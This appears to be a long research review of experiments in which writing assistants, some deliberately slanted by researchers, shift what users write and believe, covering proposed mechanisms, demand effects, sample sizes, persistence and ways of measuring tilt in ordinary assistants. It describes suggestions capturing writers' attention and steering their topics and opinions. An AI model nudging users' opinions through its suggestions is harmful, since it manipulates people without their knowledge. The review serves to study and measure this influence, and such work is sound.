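In studies of role-playing a few years earlier, Irving Janis and Bert King had found that people who had to give a talk for one side tended to move further towards it than people who only listened. One explanation is biased scanning, in which a speaker composing a case for one side searches memory for points that support it and neglects the rest, so the supporting points come to mind more easily afterwards. An assistant could have this effect if its suggestions started the writer searching for points on one side.

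The last candidate, agenda-setting, comes from research on news, which found that press coverage influences which issues the public considers important. Bhat and colleagues think suggestions may work similarly. A parent who has just read several suggestions about fairness will probably judge tests by how fair they are, even if half the suggestions called tests fair and half called them unfair.

These explanations make different predictions:

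| Explanation | Effect of reading the same arguments as a list | Effect on writers who accept nothing | Who should shift most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | About as large as co-writing | A shift, if they read the suggestions | People who know little about the issue |
| Deference | About as large, if readers think the source is the same | A shift, if they trust the assistant | People who think the assistant is an expert |
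| Self-perception | Smaller | Little, unless their own sentences also lean | People with weak opinions |
| Cognitive dissonance | Smaller | Little, unless their own sentences also lean | People who disagreed but felt free to refuse |
| Biased scanning | Smaller | A shift, if suggestions steer what they recall | People who build on the suggestions |
| Agenda-setting | Some shift, because a list also raises topics | A shift | People who had not decided what to write about |

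Several of these mechanisms could operate at once. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 experiments, told Dolan that dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning were possible mechanisms, but that the experiments were not designed to identify which was responsible.

### How the older findings have fared

Much of the evidence that people can talk themselves into a view comes from induced compliance, in which researchers ask people to argue for something they oppose and then ask for their opinion. Since the 1960s, many researchers have also varied how free people feel to say no. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* explains the reasoning: people who had no choice can tell themselves that somebody made them do it, so they should feel less tension and less need to change their minds.

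In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind (*d* = 2.40) with an essay in favour of banning alcohol on campus, but they had only ten people in each group. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment with some improvements, recruiting 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of an unpopular university policy, such as a rise in tuition fees. Experimenters reminded some students that participation was voluntary and asked for signed consent, and simply told others to begin. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, proposed other topics for a university committee to look into.

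The reminder made people feel freer to decline, by 0.77 standard deviations, but made no detectable difference to their attitudes (*d* = −0.03, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.04). That range excludes even a small effect by the usual rule of thumb. However, students who had argued for the policy ended up less opposed to it than students who had written about other topics.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, concede that this justifies some scepticism about their result. But they point out that nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups and had still counted as support for the theory. They also reviewed 104 older studies of the same type, none of which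 was preregistered. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and none had the roughly 86 per group needed to detect an effect of typical size for social psychology.

This counts against dissonance as an explanation of co-writing, and against self-perception too. An essay written on instruction is poor evidence of its writer's opinion, so on Bem's theory people should also learn less about their own opinions from an essay they had to write. Biased scanning fits better, because students have to search for arguments whether or not they feel free to refuse.

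Still, the replication is only indirect evidence about writing assistants. The students knew they were making a case on request, while people writing with an assistant believe they are giving their own opinion. The students who wrote about other topics may not have thought about tuition fees at all, so the surviving effect could come from considering the other side, whether or not one writes about it. The experiment had no comparison group that read a ready-made list of arguments for higher fees.

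### The static-text control

In their experiment on standardized testing, Williams-Ceci and colleagues included a control group that read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing alone. If the shift came entirely from the arguments, and people took in as much from the list as from the suggestions, this group's opinions should have moved as far as those of the group that wrote with the assistant. The control group's opinions moved less, though Dolan does not give the size of the difference.

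Suppose average support for testing, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 3.00 in the control group, 3.20 in the static-text group and 3.45 in the co-writing group. Reading the arguments and then writing alone shifts support by 0.20 points. Meeting the arguments as suggestions while writing adds another 0.25, for a total shift of 0.45. All three groups wrote an essay on the same issue, so writing an essay can't by itself explain any of these differences.

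With a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the earlier examples, 0.25 points is a *d* of about 0.21. If the 1,485 participants were divided evenly, the margin of error would put the effect between about 0.10 and 0.40 points. An experiment of this size could show fairly convincingly that co-writing adds something, but not whether it adds half as much as reading or twice as much.

The 0.20 and the 0.25 don't cleanly separate the effect of information from the effect of writing, because people who write with an assistant also read the arguments differently from people given a list. A suggestion appears while the writer is deciding what to say next, whereas the static-text group read everything before starting and may have forgotten some of it by the time they answered the attitude questions. The same argument may also appear in several suggestions but only once in a list. And because each suggestion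 continues the writer's own sentence, the model may happen to pick an argument that suits what that person has already said.

People who write with an assistant may also read more argument than people who are given a list. At about 24 words per suggestion, someone who paused ten times could see 240 words of argument. In the 2023 social media experiment, suggestions were on the screen for an average of 109 to 112 seconds of a writing session that lasted about 250 seconds. Someone who skims a list for twenty seconds reads much less. If that happened in the testing experiment, part of the extra 0.25 in the example would be ordinary persuasion that worked better because people gave the arguments more attention.

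The control therefore suggests that the interface probably has some effect beyond that of a list of arguments. It doesn't show whether the interface gets people to write differently or to read more closely. The reported shift among people who accepted no suggestions doesn't settle this either. They can't have inferred their opinion from sentences they had accepted, but the suggestions may have influenced the sentences they wrote themselves.

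Other experiments have had less informative comparison groups. The Michigan researchers who had people co-write stories about policy problems also found more change from co-writing than from reading. But their readers saw a different story, written by an expert, so both the text and the activity differed. The University of Chicago account of the hiring experiment attributes its result to the words evaluators used rather than to persuasion. But all the evaluators wrote with suggestions, and none just read the phrases about Jennifer's competence. Reading "analytical and logical approach" might have raised their opinion of her without any writing.

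### What writers do when a suggestion appears

*Reactive Writers* is the most detailed attempt to find out what happens between seeing a suggestion and changing one's mind. Bhat and colleagues recruited 19 people from the US and UK and randomly gave each an assistant whose suggestions favoured or criticised social media. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they replayed each participant's writing session from the software's logs, pausing to ask questions such as what the participant had been planning to write at that point.

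From these interviews, the researchers describe a three-stage process that begins with what they call attention capture. Participants started with their own ideas, such as friends they had made during the pandemic, but when they paused to think, a suggestion appeared. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one, a trained writer who began typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. Another was still trying to form a sentence mentally when the assistant supplied one.

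The next pattern is agreement-governed inclusion, in which writers kept a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it. Several accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, because they saw nothing wrong with them. Accepting a suggestion was less work than thinking of a point, and many writers admired the prose. Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they began pressing the tab key before they had finished reading a suggestion. An opinionated model can easily meet this standard, since a person with mixed feelings about social media can agree with most criticisms of it and most compliments.

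In the third stage, post-hoc personalization, writers shortened the suggestion, swapped in words they used more often, or added an example from their lives. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, felt that it was too generic, and explained from personal experience why they agreed. The same participant deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. That edit changed the claim, but the sentence was still about whether social media is good for society.

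Even rejected suggestions influenced what participants wrote. Two participants disagreed with suggestions so strongly that they wrote rebuttals, so the suggestions still determined their subject. The effect on attitudes could go in either direction, since writing a rebuttal may strengthen a person's original view.

Bhat and colleagues summarize the change as going from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?" They link the third stage to research on self-persuasion, in which arguments people develop themselves influence them more than outside arguments, especially when they feel free to choose. The multi-laboratory replication gives reason to doubt that feeling free to choose strengthens the effect, but the idea that people convince themselves by elaborating on a point doesn't depend on that.

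The interviews also contain persuasion by argument. One participant said that a suggestion had "kinda convinced me that the cons are more", after which they thought less about the advantages. The suggestion persuaded the participant and then narrowed what they thought about. An experiment that classified each person under only one of these effects would misclassify this participant.

### Tracing topics through keystroke logs

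Nineteen interviews can show that something happens but not how often, so Bhat and colleagues turned to the logs of the 2023 social media experiment. These record what each person typed, what the assistant suggested, what the person accepted and how long they paused. After removing sessions with incomplete records or extreme writing times, they had 1,291 sessions: 462 without an assistant, 423 with the favourable assistant and 406 with the critical one.

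The logs support the idea that suggestions take up attention. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, yet finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. From the control group's pauses, the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been on screen for a total of 72 seconds. Writers with an assistant spent roughly 40 seconds more than that in pauses long enough to bring up a suggestion, and probably used much of the extra time to read and judge the suggestions.

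To trace ideas from suggestions into posts, the researchers had GPT-3.5 propose several thousand topics for a sample of the sentences, then used software to group the topics into 40 clusters. Two researchers merged these by hand into 20, combining anxiety and depression, for example, into mental health. GPT-4o then divided what participants wrote between pauses, and the suggestions that followed, into segments and assigned each segment a topic.

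Participants took up topics from the assistant's suggestions. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in posts written with it. The topic also made up 7.5% of the text that these participants typed themselves rather than accepted from the assistant. Across all topics, each additional suggestion a person saw was associated with about 4.4 more words on its topic, about two of which were the person's own.

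Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in a person's post by 3.97. In the text that people wrote themselves, it multiplied the odds by 1.65. These are again ratios of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), not of percentages. If 20% of people would write about a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, an odds ratio of 3.97 would raise that to about 50%, and one of 1.65 to about 29%.

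The 1.65 is more interesting, because accepting a suggested sentence about addiction automatically puts addiction in the post. But the figure includes people who accepted half a sentence and typed the rest, so it doesn't show that suggestions had this effect on people who accepted nothing.

Bhat and colleagues caution that their work is "not strictly causal". A language model continues the text it receives, so a person who types "My teenage son can't put his phone down" is likely to get a suggestion about addiction. The topic then appears in both the suggestions and the post, even though the writer chose it. This effect must account for part of both odds ratios, but its size can't be measured from the logs alone.

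The comparison between groups doesn't have that problem, because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about. It is less certain that the change of topic changed their opinions, because the analysis did not test whether the people whose topics shifted most also shifted most in opinion. Even if they did, the change of opinion might have led to the change of topic.

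### Why it misleads to compare people who accepted suggestions with people who did not

If accepting the assistant's words changes people's minds, the opinions of people who accepted more of them should have shifted further. Jakesch and colleagues argue along these lines that the model's strong influence on people who often accepted its suggestions supports the view that behaviour was part of the cause. This is weak evidence because, in their data, people who probably agreed with the assistant from the start accepted more of its suggestions.

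If people who already agree with the assistant accept more of its suggestions, that alone can create a large gap in opinion between those who accept suggestions and those who don't. Imagine 100 people who write with an assistant that favours testing but doesn't change their opinions. Half of them support testing and would answer 4 on the five-point scale, and half oppose it and would answer 2. Forty of the supporters accept suggestions, but only ten of the opponents do. The people who accepted suggestions then average 3.6, and the people who didn't average 2.4. The assistant caused none of this 1.2-point gap, which is more than twice the shift reported in the testing experiment.

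Measuring opinions beforehand, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in their second experiment, lets researchers compare how far each person's opinion moved. But people who accept suggestions may differ in other ways that affect how easily they change their minds. In the interviews, the trained writer rejected suggestions because they came too early for the structure of the piece, and another participant found them unoriginal. People with that much confidence in their own writing might also have firmer opinions.

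A change of opinion can also lead users to accept more suggestions during a session. If the second suggestion persuades someone, they will find later ones easier to accept. By the end, they have accepted many suggestions and changed their mind, and it looks as if accepting the suggestions caused the change. No measurement taken before the session can correct for this.

### Designs that would separate the explanations

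Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to different versions of the assistant, each with one feature removed. To test whether accepting text matters, they could show some participants suggestions at the cursor as usual but give them no key for accepting them. These participants would read the same kind of text at the same moments. If their attitudes shifted as much as those of people who could accept suggestions, accepting the text would not be an important part of the cause. A few participants would no doubt copy suggestions by hand, but researchers could detect this in the keystroke logs.

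A fairer static-text control would match what people read. The researchers could pair each reader with a co-writer and, before the reader began to write, show the reader the same suggestions the co-writer had seen, in the same order and for the same number of seconds. Both would then see the same amount of text, with the same repetition. But the suggestions wouldn't be fitted to the reader's own half-finished sentences as they were to the co-writer's, so any remaining difference could still come from that fit as well as from the writing.

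The timing of suggestions is easy to randomize. One group could see suggestions about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing, as in the 2023 experiment, and another only after ten seconds, or after listing three points of their own. If attention capture is important, early suggestions should shift attitudes more, even when both groups read the same number. The experimenters would have to check that both groups read the same number of suggestions, because people who have already planned their argument may pause less and see fewer of them.

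Isolating the effect of agenda-setting requires an assistant that favours certain topics without favouring a side. For standardized testing, one version could write only about fairness to poorer pupils and another only about how schools use their time, each with equally strong points for and against testing. If people who wrote with the two versions ended up with different attitudes to testing, one-sided arguments couldn't be the reason. Such assistants should be possible to build, because both the favourable and the critical assistant in the social media logs raised friends and family, which suggests that a single topic can support either side.

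To test for deference, researchers would instead show participants identical suggestions but vary the description of their source, such as an expert system or a basic typing aid. Each of these experiments would have to be large, because it compares two versions that may both shift opinion. Researchers would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2. They would need about 1,600 per group for a difference of 0.1, which is plausible if several mechanisms each contribute a little.

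## Is the measured shift a real and lasting change of opinion?

Co-writing experiments measure attitudes with survey questions, which participants usually answer soon after they finish writing. If the parent from the earlier example gives a more favorable answer about standardized tests, their opinion may have changed, but they may also be trying to help the researchers or to avoid contradicting the post they just wrote. Random assignment doesn't rule out these explanations, because slanted suggestions could both change people's minds and reveal what the researchers want to hear.

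### Do participants say what they think researchers want to hear?

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the social media experiment was for. Most believed it was about people's views on social media or how they use writing assistants. Only about 14% mentioned that the assistant might influence opinions. If those people had produced the entire shift of 0.22 standard deviations to please the researchers, they would have had to move by an average of about 1.6 standard deviations. They would also have needed to know which way to move, but most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

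The 14% may be too low, since it counts only people who brought up the idea themselves. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), 33% of survey respondents who had no information about a study's hypothesis picked the right one from a list of six or seven, though some of them must have been guessing.

Distractor questions on unrelated topics, like those in the 2026 testing experiment that Dolan describes, make a study's purpose harder to guess. They probably work less well here than in an ordinary survey, because participants had just written an essay on one of the topics they were asked about.

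Even people who guess a study's purpose may not change their answers to fit it. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people, and randomly told some of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw an article stressing the group's right to free speech. Knowing the hypothesis did not increase the effect of this article or of the treatments in the other experiments. Telling some people in one survey to expect a positive effect and others a negative one also made no difference.

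Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about attacking a hypothetical country. It had no detectable effect on people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. So some participants can produce the expected result when paid to, but they don't seem to do it otherwise.

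Other researchers have found much the same. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,254 people recruited through Prolific, which also supplied the participants for the social media experiment. One of the three experiments tested an intervention on attitudes towards social groups. Telling people the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), concludes that demand effects are likely to have limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

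The main evidence on the other side is *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combines 252 effects from 52 studies. On average, telling participants what the researchers expected moved their responses in that direction by 0.21 standard deviations, almost exactly the size of the attitude shift in the social media experiment. But people in the social media experiment weren't told and had to guess. If 14% guessed correctly and each moved by 0.21, the average would move by only 0.03. If a third guessed correctly, it would move by 0.07, about a third of the measured shift.

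That calculation uses an average, and the effects varied widely. The meta-analysis estimates that a new study might find anything from a 0.46 shift away from the hypothesis to a 0.89 shift towards it. An effect at the top of that range would explain the whole result even if only a third of participants guessed the hypothesis.

Online studies may fail to find demand effects only because participants aren't paying attention. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, attributes this objection to a researcher named Sood. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it. People in a co-writing experiment spend several minutes composing a text, so they are probably more engaged than people clicking through a questionnaire, and might be better at guessing the experiment's purpose.

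Testing directly for experimenter demand would be better than borrowing estimates from other kinds of study. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) led participants to believe that the researchers wanted a particular result, and used the change in their responses to set limits on how far such beliefs could distort a result. Across 11 standard tasks, the limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers studying co-writing could do the same by telling one random group that they expect people to move towards the assistant's view, and another that they expect people to move away from it.

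The second 2026 experiment came close to this when it warned some participants about the assistant's bias. The warning gave them a strong clue about the study's purpose, yet the shift stayed about the same. This is some evidence against demand effects. However, the warning could have made some people resist the suggestions and others go along with what they thought the researchers expected, and the two reactions might have cancelled out.

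### Staying consistent with the post

The parent may not care what the researchers want but still feel silly opposing tests two minutes after praising them. Williams-Ceci described cognitive dissonance to Dolan as a reaction in which people "consciously adjusted their self-reported attitude" to match what they had written. If that is all that happened, it hardly counts as a change of opinion.

People may report opinions that match their post in order to stay consistent with what they wrote. This could explain the reported shift even among people who accepted no suggestions, since they wrote the sentences themselves. A delay between the post and the question helps rule this out only if it is long enough that the post no longer affects the answer.

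Researchers could learn more by measuring an outcome that participants don't connect with their post. They could let people divide a small bonus between an organisation that supports standardized testing and one that opposes it, or have a different research team ask about testing a few weeks later. If the parent still gives a more favourable answer to a stranger who has never seen the post, the wish to look consistent is a poor explanation. The parent may have persuaded themselves in order to resolve the inconsistency between the post and their earlier opinion, but that would still be a real change of opinion, even if the cause is odd.

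### When to ask for the earlier opinion

With random assignment, researchers don't strictly need to measure people's opinions beforehand, and both the social media experiment and the testing experiment relied on answers given after the task. Comparing those answers between groups can't show whose opinions changed.

The obvious remedy is to ask each participant for their opinion just before the writing task, but Jakesch and colleagues avoided this because of commitment effects. A parent who has just ticked "oppose" may write a more strongly opposed post, and may repeat that answer afterwards to avoid looking indecisive. The first question could also prompt the parent to think more carefully about testing, or reveal what the study is about.

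*Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* compared survey experiments that did and didn't ask the opinion question beforehand. Across six studies, asking it beforehand caused little or no distortion. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, with 13,163 American adults in three samples, one of them recruited to represent the population. Each person took part in six experiments, such as one that told people foreign aid was about 1% of the federal budget. Asking the question twice made the measured effects slightly but consistently smaller. Jordan and colleagues still recommend it for most studies, because the gain in precision outweighs the small bias.

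If the same holds for co-writing, asking people for their opinion beforehand would make an assistant's influence look a little weaker than it is. But the commitment could be stronger when people then write a whole post about the opinion they have just stated.

Jakesch and colleagues asked people afterwards about their earlier opinions, but the assistant had also shifted what people remembered, by 14% of the standard deviation of the remembered opinions. Jordan and colleagues describe a similar problem in one of the earlier studies, with 965 students, where many people whose answers had changed said that their opinions had not.

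Suppose average support for testing is 3.0 before the task and 3.3 afterwards, but people remember their earlier support as 3.15. Subtracting the remembered figure from the final one gives a shift of 0.15 points, half the real shift. Someone who opposed social media, changed their mind and forgot doing so would also count as having agreed with the favourable assistant all along.

Measuring opinions weeks in advance, as in the second 2026 experiment, avoids recall errors and gives people time to forget their first answer. News or conversations may change their opinions in the meantime, but this should affect the assisted and control groups alike. The control group's attitudes did not change, which suggests that writing about the issue did not shift opinion by itself.

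The main drawback of a two-part study is that some people don't come back for the second part. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes the design doesn't reduce the number of participants. If researchers assign people to an assistant only when they return, those who leave earlier can't make the groups unequal, but their absence can still make the remaining participants less typical of the public.

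### How many participants an experiment needs

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the assistant has the effect researchers are looking for, the experiment has an 80% chance of giving a statistically significant result, and if the assistant has no effect, only a 5% chance. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of *d* (the typical size of its random error) is about √(2/*n*). An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of that, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total:

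*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because *d* is squared. An experiment needs 392 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2, and 6,272 per group to detect an effect of 0.05.

Measuring people's opinions before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in their final answers comes from differences that already existed. If this baseline has a correlation of 0.8 with the final answer, it accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation. Adjusting for it leaves 36%, so the experiment needs only 36% as many people, or about 141 per group instead of 392.

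| True effect (*d*) | People per group, opinion measured only afterwards | People per group, with a baseline correlated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 564 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 2,258 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 14,112 |

Jordan and colleagues cite similar savings from earlier work: detecting an effect of 0.2 takes a total of around 1,000 people without a baseline and between 200 and 600 with one, depending on the correlation. Opinions on a familiar issue may well be stable enough for a correlation of 0.8, but answers on an issue people have hardly considered might change from week to week for no particular reason. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number needed only from 392 to 294, and losing a quarter of the participants between sessions would cancel that benefit.

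### Why a non-significant result doesn't show that nothing happened

An experiment with 100 people per group would miss a true effect of 0.2 about seven times in ten. A company that ran such a test on its writing assistant and found "no significant effect" would have learned very little. A company could also keep its test small to get a reassuring result.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, demonstrate this with a different kind of test. They took data from about 450 people who had rated their support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. They used a standard test to check whether the first question's effect on the second answer depended on which wording came first, and found no significant difference. They then created a known difference by subtracting 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answer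 of everyone who had seen "welfare" first, and the test still found no significant difference.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, they choose the smallest effect they would care about. Suppose a company chooses a *d* of 0.1. In an ordinary test, it would check whether the data contradict the assumption that the assistant has no effect. In an equivalence test, it has to show that the data contradict both the assumption that the effect is 0.1 or higher and the assumption that it is −0.1 or lower. To do this, it calculates a 90% confidence interval around its estimate and checks whether the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

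With 500 people per group and no baseline, this interval extends about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would narrowly fail the test. With 2,000 people per group, it extends about 0.05 on either side, so an estimate of 0.02 gives a range from −0.03 to 0.07. The company can then reasonably say that any effect is smaller than 0.1, but not that it is smaller than 0.05.

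To have an 80% chance of passing when the assistant has no effect, the company would need about 1,700 people per group for a limit of 0.1, or about 6,900 for a limit of 0.05. Adjusting for baseline opinions that correlate 0.8 with final opinions would reduce these to roughly 600 and 2,500. The limit is the most important choice in the test, and it isn't a statistical one. A shift of 0.1 in one user's view of fracking is trivial to that user, but it may matter if the assistant has millions of users.

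An experiment can also find an effect that is statistically significant but smaller than the limit. With 10,000 people per group, an estimate of 0.04 would be clearly above zero and clearly below 0.1, so the right conclusion would be that the assistant shifts opinion slightly.

### How long the shift lasts

The published co-writing results cover only the short term. Dolan notes that the 2026 experiments can't show whether the shift persists for weeks or months. Jakesch and colleagues, discussing the ethics of their experiment, described the shift as "likely transient" and no greater than people ordinarily experience from advertising. They were judging the risk to participants, and they list persistence among the questions for future studies.

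Advertising is a useful comparison because its effects on opinion often fade quickly once people stop seeing the advertisements. But people who write with an assistant have put some of the argument into their own words, which might help them remember it. They may also have written about the issue only because an experiment required it, and never think about it again.

Jakesch and colleagues later showed that a follow-up would be practical. They invited participants from the experiment and its pilot studies back for a debriefing, for $0.50, and 1,469 people completed it. They could have measured whether the shift lasted, for little extra money, by asking these people about social media before explaining the experiment. But participants have to remain unaware of the manipulation until the follow-up, and an ethics board might reasonably object to that in a month-long study of opinions on the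 death penalty.

A follow-up also needs more people than the original experiment. If half of a 0.22 shift lasted a month, detecting the remaining 0.11 would take about 1,300 people per group without a baseline and about 470 with a good one. A repeat of the social media experiment with its original 500 people per group could easily find a significant shift on the first day and no significant shift a month later, even if half of it remained.

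### Writing with the same assistant every day

Each participant in the social media experiment used the assistant once. Jakesch and colleagues argue that their design may therefore underestimate the effect that even a weakly slanted model could have on opinions, since people use real products repeatedly.

The best evidence that small influences can build up comes from a very different task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad. Participants did 150 rounds alone, then 300 rounds in which they answered, saw the answer of an AI system that called about 65% of groups sad, and could then change their own. The researchers tracked the first answer people gave for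 each group, before they saw the AI system's.

Participants called 49.9% of groups sad before they interacted with the AI system, 50.7% in the first block of rounds with it, and 61.4% in the last. A test that stopped after the first block would have shown almost no influence. When the answers came from other people, whose bias was smaller, participants did not become more biased over time.

This result is not a reliable forecast for political opinions. The faces appeared too briefly for anyone to be sure of their judgments, so it made sense to learn from a system that might be better at the task. Participants also saw hundreds of examples in one sitting, whereas the parent may write about standardized testing twice a year. And they had no news, friends or prior convictions to counter the system's influence.

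How much a repeated influence builds up depends on how much of it fades between sessions. If every session adds a shift of *s*, and a fraction *k* of the accumulated shift survives until the next session, the shift measured just after writing approaches *s* ÷ (1 − *k*) over many sessions. If each session adds 0.2 and half survives, the shift levels off at 0.4. If a tenth survives, it levels off at about 0.22, barely more than the effect of a single session. If nine-tenths survives, the formula gives 2.0, which is hard to believe because users would probably have heard all the assistant's arguments or learned to ignore its suggestions long before the shift grew that large.

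Somebody who writes about housing policy for a living might see an assistant's suggestions on that issue every day, so even a shift that mostly fades within a week could accumulate. Testing this would require giving people the same assistant for several weeks and measuring their opinions both during that time and after they stopped using it.

### Paid participants and unusually slanted assistants

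People paid $1.50 to write on a research website may accept suggestions to finish sooner. They also have little to lose if the post doesn't quite represent them, unlike a parent posting in a discussion that their neighbours will read. Experiments with these participants could therefore overstate an assistant's influence on text. The participants in the social media experiment were also better educated than Americans in general, with 57% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

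Experience with research may make the measured shift in attitudes smaller. Mummolo and Peterson cite studies that found smaller effects among people who had taken part in many experiments than among newcomers. They also point out that inattentive participants reduce the measured effect, because people who don't read the material effectively haven't received the treatment. The shift might therefore be larger among ordinary users who care about what they are writing, unless caring about the issue also makes their opinions harder to change.

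Selective dropout is a smaller worry. About 6% of people who started the social media experiment did not finish, and some may have left because the assistant annoyed them. Even if 6% left each group, and social media would have been called good by everyone who left the control group and no one who left the favourable assistant, the gap between the groups in the share calling it good would still be about 3 percentage points, down from 10. The real distortion must be much smaller.

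The strength of the slant is harder to dismiss, because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant strongly opinionated and expect deployed products to express opinions less consistently. If the shift were proportional to the slant, an assistant a tenth as slanted would move attitudes by about 0.02 standard deviations in one session. Detecting that would take 39,200 people per group without a baseline measurement, and even a slight demand effect could be larger than the shift.

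However, the shift in opinion may not be proportional to the assistant's slant. A mild slant might have more influence than expected because it gives people less to object to, or none at all because the suggestions for the other side cancel it out. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to assistants that favour one side in 55%, 70% or 85% of their suggestions and comparing the shifts.

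## Do ordinary assistants, not built to take sides, tilt what people write?

The Cornell researchers slanted their assistants on purpose. If ordinary products don't lean at all, the attitude shifts in those experiments are mainly a warning about what a company or government could do deliberately. In 2026, three teams published studies of how ordinary models change people's writing. One found that people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays, another that assistants made writers seem more extreme, and a third that models pushed posts towards particular sides.

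### Measuring directional tilt

Suppose a supporter and an opponent of standardized testing each draft a post about it. Raters score the posts from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour), giving the supporter's +0.6 and the opponent's −0.6. Both writers then ask the same assistant to improve their posts. The raters, who don't know which posts the assistant has edited, score the new versions +0.5 and −0.3.

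The supporter's post moved by −0.1 and the opponent's by +0.3. The average of these movements is the assistant's directional tilt:

tilt = (−0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = +0.1

Extremity is a post's distance from the middle of the scale, in either direction. The assistant made both posts milder, reducing extremity by 0.1 for the supporter and 0.3 for the opponent, an average of 0.2.

An assistant can make posts less extreme without tilting them, and vice versa. If the posts had come back at +0.4 and −0.4, their average extremity would still have fallen by 0.2, but with no tilt. If they had come back at +0.7 and −0.5, the tilt would have been +0.1 with no change in average extremity.

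The drafts have to be split equally between the two sides and be about equally strong. If nine in ten drafts had favoured testing, the average movement would have been 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.3 = −0.06, and the same assistant would have seemed to lean slightly against testing. That figure would still be useful to a website whose users were nine-to-one in favour, but it would reflect the mix of users as much as the assistant.

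Researchers also need to count posts that change sides. If an assistant moves a post from −0.1 to +0.3, the post's extremity rises by 0.2, but the opinion in it has been reversed, not strengthened.

Any rewriting changes a text a little, so a good test compares the assistant's edits with another kind of rewriting. Abdulhai and colleagues used second drafts that the students had written themselves. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, used software to translate messages into German and back, which rewords a text without trying to improve it.

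### How rating errors affect the result

Random errors in the ratings largely average out over many drafts. Suppose each rating is typically off by 0.3, which is a lot on this scale. With 400 drafts rated before and after editing, the average movement would typically be off by only about 0.3 × √2 ÷ √400 ≈ 0.02, so a tilt of 0.1 would be easy to see.

Random rating errors distort the measure of extremity more than the measure of tilt. Researchers often pick drafts that raters have placed clearly on one side, and some of those drafts will be there partly by mistake. A second rating would put them closer to the middle on average, even if nobody had edited them, and this looks like a loss of extremity. It should affect both sides about equally, so it shouldn't look like a tilt.

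Systematic errors are worse because adding more drafts doesn't reduce them. If raters scored polished prose as 0.1 more favourable to testing than rough prose that makes the same argument, that error alone would produce the whole tilt in the example.

People can rate the stance of a clear text quite reliably. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) studied what models write when a user asks for a text about a political issue without naming a side. Two of the researchers sorted 500 of these texts into five positions, from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a sixth category for refusals, and disagreed on only 14. Of the 13 language models they then tested as raters, the best scored 0.77 on macro F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms across the categories and equals 1 for a perfect rater. Its score rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged "entirely"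 with "mostly" on each side, and it almost never mistook support for opposition. A model like this can detect when a post has changed sides, but it is less reliable at detecting when a post has become slightly stronger or weaker.

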